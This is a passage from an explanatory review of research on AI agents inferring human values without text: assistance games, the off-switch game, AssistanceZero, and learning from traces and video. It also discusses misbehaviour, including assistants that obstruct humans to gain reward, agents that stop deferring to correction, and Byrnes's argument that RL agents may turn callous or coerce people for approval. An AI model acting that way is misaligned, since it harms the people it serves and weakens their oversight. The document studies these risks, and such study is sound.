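Watching people in both kitchens would show which of the three is right. If people share more when they give up less by sharing, b is positive, and the size of the increase shows how large b is. An agent could learn a great deal about generosity this way, and Villin and Dimitrakakis relied on the same principle when they moved cooks between groups.

This works only because the example assumes that people like getting points. An observer could instead suppose that people dislike both their own points and their neighbour's, and reliably choose what they like less. This explanation would also predict 27% in the first kitchen and 73% in the second, and it would match the first row in every other possible kitchen, so no amount of watching could rule it out. The designers of a text-free agent would have to rule it out themselves before the agent started watching anyone.

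## Playing and working alongside people whose goals are hidden

So far the agent has watched people who act as if nobody were there, but people who work together often show each other what they want. A cook with a new helper may hold up a tomato, wait beside the right pot, or take a bowl out of the helper's hands. An agent working next to her could learn from these actions, and it could also act in ways that make her wishes easier to see.

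### One goal that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an example about coffee to show that a machine should want a person to get what she wants, which is different from wanting the same things. If a robot watches someone make coffee every morning, infers that coffee is rewarding, and adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself. The paper also points out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone to make it. A good teacher would show the newcomer where the spare coffee is and let them try the machine, even if their first attempt goes badly.

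They proposed a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one reward function. The function depends on θ, which stands for whatever the human wants. She knows θ, and the machine starts with only a probability for each value it might have. Together they try to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ) ]

where sₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ and mₜ are what the human and the machine do, and γ is the discount factor. The human can use θ when she chooses an action. The machine can use only what it has seen.

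The formula doesn't directly reward learning or teaching. The machine still has a reason to learn θ because it can't help much without it, and the human has a reason to reveal θ because she will get better help. A similar 2014 model treated the human as part of the machine's surroundings, which left her with no reason to teach.

In one example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items first, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1.

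She should do this whenever 1 + 50 is more than both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which is true when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A robot that assumed she was working for herself would infer that she had no preference. Her choice is slightly misleading about θ, but it still gets her the right supplies.

### When to ask before acting

The machine's uncertainty also gives it a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same researchers, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide.

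Suppose an agent helping to build a house is considering knocking down a wall. Knocking it down is worth 10 to its partner if she wants the wall gone and −10 if she doesn't. Let p be the agent's probability that she wants it gone and e the chance that she gives the wrong answer if asked. Knocking it down without asking is worth 10(2p − 1) on average, asking her and doing what she says is worth 10(p − e), and doing nothing is worth 0.

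| Probability that she wants the wall gone | Act at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With these stakes, asking is better than acting whenever she is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that is unsure whether an action is good or bad for a perfectly rational person always does better by letting that person decide. They also showed that an agent can lose its reason to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't.

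An agent can be certain about a person's goal and still be wrong. If its designers left her real goal off the list of goals it considers, more evidence may only make it surer of some other goal, and it will treat her objections as mistakes. An agent trained without human text has no independent way to check that list.

### People who know someone is learning from them

The theory predicts that people will act differently when someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). In their example, someone cooking chicken for dinner just washes their hands, but someone teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees the handwashing, because it shows that raw chicken mustn't touch other food.

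In their model, a demonstrator who wants to convey a reward function R chooses a path with a probability proportional to

P(R | path)^α

where P(R | path) is how strongly an observer would believe in R after seeing the path, and α is how hard the demonstrator tries to be clear. If one path would leave the observer 80% sure and another 50% sure, a demonstrator with α = 1 takes the clearer path 62% of the time. With α = 4 it is 87%.

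In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid towards one of three goals. The researchers told half of them to reach the goal and the other half to show a partner where it was, for a bonus that depended on how well the partner did. For two of the goals, one route was harder to mistake for a route to somewhere else. Reaching the goal by any route revealed its location, but people showing a partner the goal still took the clearer route about 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the others.

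The second experiment was closer to teaching a rule. Some colours of tile were safe and stepping on others lost points, and the 58 participants knew which were which. Those who were just playing took short routes, while those showing someone the rule wandered back and forth over several safe colours, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the players. Both groups won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which recovered the true rewards more accurately from the routes meant to teach, even though it did not account for teaching.

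People may also teach by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a cooking example in which a person who wants a particular recipe does best to wait, because picking up any ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot.

### What a learner gains by expecting to be taught

An agent that expects a person to teach it can learn more from the same action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. A person and a robot start with two stacked blocks, and each will add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. She puts her block at the side.

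A robot that assumes she is working alone reasons that this was the only good move for the wide shape and one of two equally good moves for the tall one. If it gave the wide shape a probability of b beforehand, the probability is now

b / [ b + ½(1 − b) ] = 2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.2 this comes to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would also have finished the tall shape. Whenever b is below a third, she cannot get the wide shape, whatever she does.

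A robot that expects the person to teach it assumes that if she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top, because that move fits only the tall shape. She put it at the side, so the robot concludes that she wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that if the teacher is fully rational, this reasoning makes the robot certain of her goal after one move, whatever it believed before.

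Other researchers have objected that such a robot depends on people really teaching it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still gives people more control, because their actions have more effect on what it does. That is true, but control helps a person little if she doesn't know she has it. If she wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, this robot will give her the wide one, while the other would have given her the tall one. The work is theory and computation, with no human participants, so we can't tell from it how often that would happen.

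The robot can also act so that the person's next choice reveals their goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 meals. Salad and stew share many ingredients, so the robot fetches those and leaves the person to decide whether the kale goes into the bowl or the pan. It looks a few moves ahead for situations in which people with different goals would act differently, and it favors actions that are useful for many meals. The method identified goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives. *MindZero* (2026) describes why it is hard to decide when to act on a guess about someone's goal. An agent that commits late can't help much, while one that commits early may help with the wrong thing and then have to undo it.

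Ghose and colleagues used the same method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot steered a person into revealing their hiding strategy and caught them sooner. A robot can therefore use the method to compete with people as well as to help them.

### AssistanceZero

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human player sees the plan of a house in Minecraft and starts building. The assistant, which uses no language, sees the blocks and the human's actions but not the plan, and has to help.

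The building site is 11 blocks by 10 by 10, and each position can hold one of ten types of block, including air. The shared reward for a step is

r = d(before) − d(after)

where d is the smallest number of blocks that the players would still have to place or break to finish the house. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

Standard reinforcement learning did badly because nearly every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The basic version built 0% of the house, and the best of several adjusted versions built 7%. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

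Their own method separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. In chess the program knows the rules and what counts as winning. The Minecraft assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor which house she wants, so a neural network has to predict both. It works like this:

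1. The network takes in everything that has happened so far. For every position on the site it gives a probability for each type of block in the finished house, and it also predicts the human's next action.
2. The assistant imagines taking some action, draws a likely human action from the predictions, and works out what the site would look like.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses it considers possible. If it gives a 70% chance that a position should hold brick, placing brick there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
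4. It repeats this many times, looking further ahead along promising lines, and favours the action that the search tried most often.
5. After a batch of play, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the actual plans, and what the human actually did.

The assistant is cautious because of step 3. When it is only 50% sure that a brick belongs, placing the brick gains nothing on average, so the assistant does better to wait or to work on something it is surer of. For instance, it learned to dig the foundation after watching the player mark it out.

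In tests on houses not seen in training, a simulated human working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, the simulated human needed 158 actions, the pair finished 80%, and the assistant built about 27% of the house. The assistant did just as well without searching during the test, so its network must have learned what the search had found.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by imitation. One predicted a human's next action, much as autocomplete predicts the next word, without seeing the plan. The other had further training on recordings of an expert helper. Neither built more than 3% of the house.

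### Sixteen players and one broken block

The researchers then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the better-trained imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Nobody told them which helper was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study was small, but real players found AssistanceZero more helpful than the imitator, which matches the results with simulated players.

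The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants most. In one case, it had built the walls too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest. It had learned from the houses in its training data that walls tend to be level, so the removal of one block was evidence that the whole row should go.

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, but a correction can carry more. A player has more than 20,000 actions to choose from, so one action can carry up to about 14 bits, though usually less because most actions are impossible at any given moment. Picking out one house from 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely ones would take about 1,329 bits. The assistant can infer which house the player wants from much less information because some houses are far more likely than others, and it had learned most of what it needs about houses before the player arrived.

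But a correction can have more than one possible reason. If someone pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, the arm may have been moving too fast or come too close, or the vase may be an heirloom that only its owner touches. The assistant could easily tell why the block was broken because height was the only sensible explanation.

### Partners who don't behave like people

AssistanceZero trained with a simulated human, and the choice of simulation mattered a great deal. Simulated humans trained purely on reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and they predicted people's actions very poorly. Behavioural cloning, which needed only 18 recordings of five people, predicted actions much better but built too slowly because its small errors added up. The best compromise combined a cloned policy with search. It finished 26% in three minutes and 91% in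 twenty, close to the 95% that people finished. Assistants trained with models of this kind also generally worked best with other simulated partners.

An agent trained among copies of itself would have no such partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this matters more in cooperation than in competition. A player who expects perfect play does better than planned when an opponent makes a mistake, but the plan may fail when a partner makes one. In their example, an agent picks a route that scores 8 if its partner also chooses well, but only 1 if the partner doesn't.

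In a version of *Overcooked* where two cooks share the kitchen and the points, agents that had practised with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a model of a human. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, they acted as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and kept bumping into any partner who didn't until that partner gave way.

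The researchers then trained a simple model to imitate human players, using about 16 recorded games in each kitchen, and trained an agent to work with that model. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored higher than the self-trained ones in three of five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers suspect this was partly because people learned to work around the self-trained agents' inflexible play.

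However much an agent practices with copies of itself, it won't learn which conventions people follow, such as who gives way in a narrow kitchen. Carroll and colleagues allowed that sufficiently varied training might make up for much of the missing human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) provides some support for this. In the study, 25 people played with four agents in one kitchen, and only the agent trained on a diverse set of conventions scored better than an expert human partner, by a barely significant margin. Such an agent can adapt to whatever its partner does, but it still wouldn't know beforehand what most people do, or that they might think it rude for doing something else.

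Training partners also need to differ in what they want, not just in how they move. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and is making tomato soup. Her AI partner, which trained with many agents that all wanted only points, ignores what she is doing and drops onions into her soup, making a mixture that matches no order. The proposed remedy is to train with partners who have their own preferences, including some that lower the score.

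### How far this reaches

The designers of these games always supplied the list of things a person might want. Ghose and colleagues wrote out 30 recipes and generated 10,000 ways of preparing each. Laidlaw and colleagues took their houses from a collection that people had built, so the assistant learned what a house looks like from human work, though not from text. A text-free agent might learn something similar by exploring a simulated town of buildings that people had designed. It is less clear where it would get a list of things people might mind.

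The software also had the plan during training, so it could score every block the assistant placed and afterwards give the network the correct house. Nobody has such a plan for what a person wants, even for something as small as a dinner party. An agent could learn from people's judgements instead, but it might then learn to win approval by misleading them, a problem assistance games were supposed to avoid.

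In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow the human to want something different in every round. They give efficient methods by which the two players' average score approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and ordinary kitchen tasks may be much easier. A more serious limitation is that the human's wishes can't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, which rules out players like those who shared more onions after a bot had helped them.

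AssistanceZero is the best evidence so far that an agent trained without human text can quickly learn what a stranger wants in a visible task, in this case the plan for a house. That is the simplest of the five kinds of value knowledge, and the game couldn't teach the agent much about the other four. Both players score for the same blocks, so neither ever gives anything up for the other, and nobody else lives on the site. If a neighbour's house stood in the way and the plan called for its bricks, the assistant would help take it apart. To learn not to, it would need a game in which the neighbour objected and its partner cared about the objection.

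## Watching people on video and reading the traces they leave

An agent could learn, without ever taking a brick, that people object to losing theirs. If bricks are useful and easy to pull out of a wall, yet nearly every wall in town is whole, people must mostly leave each other's walls alone. Learning this way takes up nobody's time, since people don't have to judge the agent or play with it. But the agent can't test a guess by doing something and seeing who minds.

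### Inferring care from an intact vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room to a purple door. Its owner, Alice, forgot to mention the vase in the middle. The robot can still work out that she wants the vase left alone, because she has been walking around the room for some time and hasn't broken it.

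This is inverse reinforcement learning with everything missing except the final moment. Let θ stand for what Alice wants. The probability of finding the room as it is now is

P(now | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

where the sum runs over every past that ends with the room in its present state. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice is noisily rational, so each θ makes some pasts likelier than others. As in the onion example, their program adjusts its guess step by step to make what it observed more probable, but here it must also work out which pasts are likely under each guess.

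Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase knocks it over on half of her walks across the room, and someone who does care knocks it over on one walk in twenty. The vase then has a 3% chance of surviving five walks by the first person and a 77% chance of surviving five by the second. If an agent initially thought there was a 10% chance that Alice cares about the vase, finding it intact after five walks would raise its estimate to 73%, and finding it intact after ten would raise it to nearly 99%. The agent would learn nothing about whether she likes the feel of the carpet, because the room looks the same whether or not she walked on it.

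Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, alongside two cautious rules that don't try to infer what anyone wants. One penalises the robot for any change from the starting state. The other penalises it for making situations permanently unreachable, for example by breaking a vase.

| What the robot had to get right | Inferring from traces | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options |
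|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on its route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pick apples without being told to | Yes | No | No |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running | Yes | No | No |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | No | Yes | Yes |

When it was penalized for any change, the robot immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple world, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice had been picking them, and picked more. In the battery world, it saw that a battery was missing and the train was running, and inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, which fits the evidence almost equally well.

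The last row shows a weakness. Alice's route never took her near that vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked straight through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to go round the vase.

The robot also needs a rough idea of how long people have been at work. If it overestimates the time, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much people care about their goals. For example, if it assumes Alice took 100 steps to pick two apples, it will infer that she probably isn't very interested in apples.

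In these tests the robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the designers had listed the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. A text-free agent could learn how its world works through practice, for example by breaking some vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the software learned both the features and a way of working backwards from the present. It could then reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of that robot in action. That robot already performed the skill perfectly, which made it a much easier subject than a person.

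The method could plausibly extend to conventions. If the shortest way between two busy doors crosses a lawn, and the grass is untrodden, people are probably keeping off it. But some things people value leave no trace of effort. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the air although nobody's actions keep it there. An agent using this method would miss that preference.

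Traces are evidence about people only if people made them. The Playroom's software rearranged the furniture for every episode, so an agent could not have learned from the layout how people like their rooms arranged. A simulated town that people had lived in for months would be far more useful.

### Predicting how pictures make people feel

An agent that watches people also has to tell what pleases them from what upsets them. Conwell, Graham and colleagues tested how much of this a vision model learns just from being trained to process pictures (*The perceptual primacy of feeling*, 2025). Hundreds of people had rated 900 photographs for arousal (how stirring they were), valence (how pleasant or unpleasant) and beauty. A second collection had ratings for beauty only.

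The researchers ran the pictures through 180 models, none of which had been built to predict feelings. They fitted a weighted sum of each model's internal activity to people's average ratings, leaving out one picture at a time and predicting its rating from the rest. Their score was

share explained = r² / s²

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and s is the correlation between the averages of two halves of the raters, adjusted for the smaller groups. Dividing by s² allows for the fact that nobody can predict noise. The average object-recognition model had an r of 0.688 for arousal, and s was 0.963, so it explained 51% of what there was to explain. The best models did better:

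| Best model of its kind | What it learned from | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 14 million images with category labels | 73% |
| RegNet | 1 billion images without labels or captions | 69% |
| CLIP | 400 million images with captions | 87% |

ConvNeXt learned categories that people had named, although Conwell and colleagues count it as purely perceptual. RegNet is therefore a better guide to what an agent trained without text could do. The difference between the two models' results was small enough that it could be due to chance.

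CLIP's lead may not come from language alone, because CLIP also learned from a different collection of pictures. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared models trained on the same images. Learning from captions rather than from the images alone added four or five percentage points in two sizes of model and nothing in the third. Combining the two methods helped more, by 12 points over captions alone in the largest size. Captions therefore help, but they probably don't account for all of CLIP's lead. Some of CLIP's captions may also have named the feeling outright, as in "a beautiful sunset".

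These results are impressive for models given no information about people's lives, but they are weakest where values are concerned. The average object-recognition model matched the group's ratings better than 78% of individual raters did for arousal and 74% for beauty, but only 17% for valence. In the main collection, the models did worst on photographs of people. Feelings also differ from values. A picture of a child getting an injection may upset someone who is glad the child is getting it.

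The models also needed people's ratings before they could predict anything. An agent with the same visual knowledge would still have to learn which of its internal patterns go with pleasure, perhaps from people's facial expressions or judgments. It would need many kinds of examples, because a formula fitted to the beauty of faces was almost useless on the main collection, with an average correlation of 0.055.

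### Two people in a three-second clip

The gap between vision and language is much wider when people interact. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 silent three-second clips of everyday actions involving two people. At least ten people rated each clip on questions such as whether the pair were acting together. The researchers fitted formulas to 200 clips and tested them on the other 50.

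They tested 348 image models, 8 video models and a smaller number of language models. The language models can't watch video, so they got at least five captions per clip, written by people who had watched it. The table gives correlations with people's ratings for one language model and two image models.

| What people rated | all-mpnet-base-v2, reading captions | DeiT-3, trained on labelled images | CLIP, trained on captioned images |
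|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Whether the two face each other | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Whether they act together | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Valence | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DeiT-3's score of 0.30 for arousal is less than half the average for object-recognition models on photographs. The drop is partly due to having fewer examples to learn from here. But a still photograph can be stirring because of what is in it, such as a snake, while recognizing two people in a kitchen is not enough to tell whether they are joking or about to hit each other.

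The comparison favors the language models because the people who wrote their captions had already done the difficult part. Whoever wrote "two friends boxing for fun" had already recognized that the two were friends. For most ratings, the language models did about as well when the researchers shuffled the words of the captions, so they seem to have relied mainly on which words the captioners chose. Training on captions also made no noticeable difference among the image models. CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of millions of captions, was no better at telling whether people were acting together than DeiT-3, which was trained without them.

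One group of models in the study had learned from video from cameras on infants' heads, which is perhaps the closest thing to what a text-free agent might see. Garcia and colleagues report that these models did relatively well but still fell short of the best predictions.

The vision models lack simple geometric information, among other things. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, reduced each of the same clips to twelve numbers giving each person's position in three dimensions and the direction they faced. These numbers predicted people's ratings nearly as well as the positions of 45 joints per body, but did much worse without depth. The joint positions beat 99% of more than 350 vision models at predicting whether the two people faced each other and 98% at predicting physical interaction, although only the advantage for facing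 was statistically clear.

This is encouraging for an agent in a simulated world, which has to learn where bodies are and which way they face just to avoid bumping into them. Qin and Isik expect that recognizing motives and intentions will take more than knowing positions and directions.

### What a model of video grasps about other people

A world model predicts what will happen next in its surroundings, and some world models learn entirely from video. V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting parts of about a million hours of video, without captions. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) tested whether V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, organise social scenes as people do. They showed 245 people three clips at a time from a set of 250 and asked which was the odd one out. From 49,484 answers, they worked out how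 similar each pair of clips seemed to people, then compared this with how similar each model's representations of the two clips were.

The smaller version of V-JEPA 2.1 explained 5.8% of the variation in people's judgements of how similar social scenes are. The best language model, given captions, explained 13.4%. Even a perfect model could explain only about 21%, because people disagree so much about similarity. The world model had therefore learned a great deal about video without sorting social scenes the way people do.

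Garcia and Isik then adjusted under 2% of the model's parameters to fit people's answers about 200 of the clips. On the other 50, the adjusted model explained 16.5%, more than the language model did. When they instead trained it to copy the language model's similarities, it explained only 12.3%, so people's answers must have contained something the captions left out.

Each answer was a choice among three clips, so it carried at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The 24,096 answers available for training therefore carried at most about 38,000 bits, roughly as much as two pages of typed text. That was enough because, as with the backflipping robot, the model had already done most of the learning on its own.

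The adjustment also helped with scenes that contained no people. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to 400 animations in which two triangles help, hinder or ignore each other, then tested it on 100 more. Using the original model, it correctly classified pairs as friendly, neutral or hostile 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Using the adjusted model, it was correct 81% of the time, about the rate at which people agree with each other. The participants were mostly young Americans at university, and the clips came from a single collection, so the model may have learned ways of seeing that are specific to that group.

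These results concern whether a scene looks hostile or friendly. None of the tests covers whether an act breaks a norm or what the people in a scene believe. For example, an observer may need to recognize that a man is looking for his keys in a drawer because he doesn't know his wife has moved them. Garcia and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 in which AI models struggled to match infants at understanding social scenes.

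Models that have read a great deal still have this difficulty. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) found that models that take in both images and text do worse than people on both kinds of reasoning. In addition, three models answered 50 pairs of questions about the same videos. Their scores on the two kinds of question being compared, such as intent and physical movement, differed by only 4 to 8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The models' trouble may come more from following video in general than from understanding other minds.

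An agent that misreads a video can fail to apply norms it knows, as an older result shows. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 judged what it would be appropriate for a robot to communicate. It agreed with people much more when it read a summary of the situation than when it saw frames from the video, and it described only half of the videos correctly. Current models see far better, but any agent still has to recognise the situation it is in, such as a funeral, to know that it shouldn't laugh.

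### Learning a reward when the actions are missing

A video shows what happens but not which muscles the person moved. The Minecraft researchers got round this by training a network to guess the missing key presses. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm learn a reward function from observations alone and find out for itself which movements earn reward. The arm had no pretraining, so it meets the definition of a wordless agent.

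Three things happen together while it practises:

1. A network learns to give high rewards to changes that look like those in the demonstrations, and low rewards to changes in the robot's own attempts.
2. A world model learns to predict what each movement will lead to.
3. The robot imagines many short sequences of movements, estimates the reward each would bring, and favours the best.

The reward network is trying to make this difference as large as possible:

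E[ r(demonstrations) ] − E[ r(robot's attempts) ]

with a penalty that stops r from changing too sharply. The Playroom's discriminator worked in much the same way.

In under 40 minutes, the arm learned to pick up and place an object. It succeeded 82% of the time at its best point in training and 68% at the end. Behavioural cloning reached 12% with the same number of demonstrations, although it had access to the actions. Using only the view from a camera fixed to the table, the arm learned to push a block with 63% success, against 26% for cloning. An arm that had already learned to place an object in one direction learned a new direction with 94% success, compared with 53% for an arm starting from scratch.

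But the demonstrations were recordings of the robot itself, with a person at the controls. A video of someone's hands would be harder to learn from, because the robot would have to work out what counts as the same change when a different body makes it. The reward also covers everything that distinguishes the demonstrations, including things the person didn't care about. If the operator always pushed the block slowly, the demonstrations wouldn't show whether this was out of caution or habit.

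Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning the reward entirely from recordings, before any agent starts to practise. The result would be a separate reward model that people could inspect, correct and reuse. They suggest learning natural movement from unlabelled video and social norms from records of successful interactions. So far they have illustrated the idea only in a toy world, where the model wrongly gave one place a high score and a correction fixed the error. Learning norms this way would also require somebody to decide which interactions had been successful.

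### What cameras miss

The entire earlier argument about inferring values from behaviour also applies to video, including the proof that any behaviour fits any reward function. Video has additional problems.

Silent video seldom shows people's reasons, or earlier agreements such as the loan of a bicycle. People often explain themselves aloud, so an agent that could hear the soundtrack might learn much more. But a million hours of recorded conversation is a huge collection of human language, even if nobody wrote it down. An agent that learned to understand it would be text-free only in a technical sense, because it would learn people's reasons from much the same source as a language model does.

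Footage also misrepresents how often things happen. Suppose families quarrel at one dinner in ten, and people post videos of one peaceful dinner in 1,000 but only one quarrel in 100,000. An agent watching the videos would see about one quarrel in 900 dinners. Films and television have the opposite bias, showing far more murders than occur in ordinary life. But drama also shows grief and outrage, which a recording of people doing chores would not, and it shows what happens in bedrooms and prisons. An agent watching it would somehow have to discover that the murder victim was an actor who didn't die.

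Absence from the recordings is especially hard to interpret. In Malomgré and Simoens's proposal, a reward model can learn from bad examples if someone supplies them, and otherwise treats whatever is unlike the recordings as implicitly bad. People wash every day but rarely film it, so an agent that took rarity on video as a sign of disapproval might conclude that people object to washing as they do to shoplifting, which is also rare on video. Lies may appear on video many times, but they look like honest remarks until someone discovers them.

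Traces can fill a few of these gaps. An agent that had never seen anyone steal a bicycle could still notice that people carry heavy locks and spend time fastening them, which would make little sense if nobody ever stole bicycles.

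## What would make an agent care about what it has learned

An agent that had seen people put heavy locks on their bicycles could work out that the owners don't want to lose them. Bicycle thieves also know this, and they steal bicycles anyway. Steven Byrnes argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning could learn everything about what people want and still have no reason of its own to leave the bicycles alone.

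### Ahmed in the queue

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who wait there get some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. An observer who already likes ice cream may join the queue, but the sight of Ahmed doesn't create a wish to queue. Set out step by step, the argument is this:

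1. Watching people teaches an agent facts, including facts about what they think and want. Facts alone don't give it new aims.
2. Understanding other minds doesn't change this. Hunters and soldiers think about what their targets are thinking, and then kill them.
3. Most people do pick up aims from those around them, because they have social drives. A social drive is a built-in source of reward that depends on how other people fare or what they think of you. It makes fitting in feel good in itself.
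4. A language model can do without social drives. When it sees in pretraining that a writer's next letter was "a", training makes it more likely to write "a" in the same place, so what it observes turns directly into what it does.
5. An agent with a body sees other people's movements but controls only its own. A prediction that Ahmed will step forward is not a command to the agent's legs.
6. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, with nothing like a social drive in its reward function, will therefore treat people well when that pays and stop when it doesn't.

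Byrnes thinks people find the conclusion strange because they so rarely meet anyone without social drives, which he estimates over 95% of people have. Clever sociopaths are among the exceptions, and they can easily pass tests of whether they understand what someone else believes. He also cites the book *The Psychopath Test*, in which talking about empathy taught one man to fake it better. If that is typical, teaching such a person about other people's feelings adds to his value knowledge and makes him more dangerous.

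The sphere-following agent provides some support for the third step, because it relied on its partner less once it could find the route by itself. People also copy selectively. In Byrnes's example, a person is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

### Agents that copy without wanting to

The fifth step doesn't hold for behavioural cloning. In the Playroom, people steered the same robot body the agent would later use, so training could teach the agent to predict their movements, as pretraining teaches a language model to predict letters. The same is true of the agent cloned from Minecraft videos. A cloned agent needs no motive to fetch a toy, and it would need no social drive to share a cake if the people it copied shared theirs.

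Byrnes says much the same about language models. He accepts that when a model acts kindly, the kindness is probably genuine, because models take most of their habits from people. But he thinks reinforcement learning weakens those habits, and in 2025 he saw small but growing amounts of callous behaviour in models trained with more of it.

An agent that started by cloning people's behavior and then trained on reward would face the same pressure. A penalty for drifting from the cloned policy, like the one used in Minecraft, would protect the consideration it had copied only while the penalty was larger than the reward for acting inconsiderately. If snatching a toy earned 5 points and the penalty for behaving so unlike the recordings was 3, the agent would learn to snatch.

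Training on people's approval also shapes behaviour directly, but it is less obvious what the agent would end up wanting. Byrnes argues that clever agents mostly come to want whatever noticeable thing tends to come just before the reward. He was replying to a reader who thought such an agent would always turn its attention to the reward signal itself. If the reward arrives when someone presses a red button, the agent wants the button pressed, and will press it itself if it can. It needn't want to open the wall and short the wire, even if it knows how the wiring works. Byrnes compares this with his own attitude to addictive drugs, which he understands but doesn't want to take.

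By that reasoning, an agent rewarded whenever people were pleased might come to want people to be pleased. That is about as close to caring as a reward for approval could bring it. Byrnes doubts that this desire would last, because the agent keeps learning. If it frightened someone into praising it and got the same reward even once, it would start to want that as well.

He also describes an exception. People who dread addiction never try the drug that would change their minds. Likewise, an agent that came to care about people early enough might refuse to threaten them, and so never learn that threats work. But an agent with bad aims could protect them in the same way. None of the experiments on approval shows which is more likely.

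### Where readers disagreed

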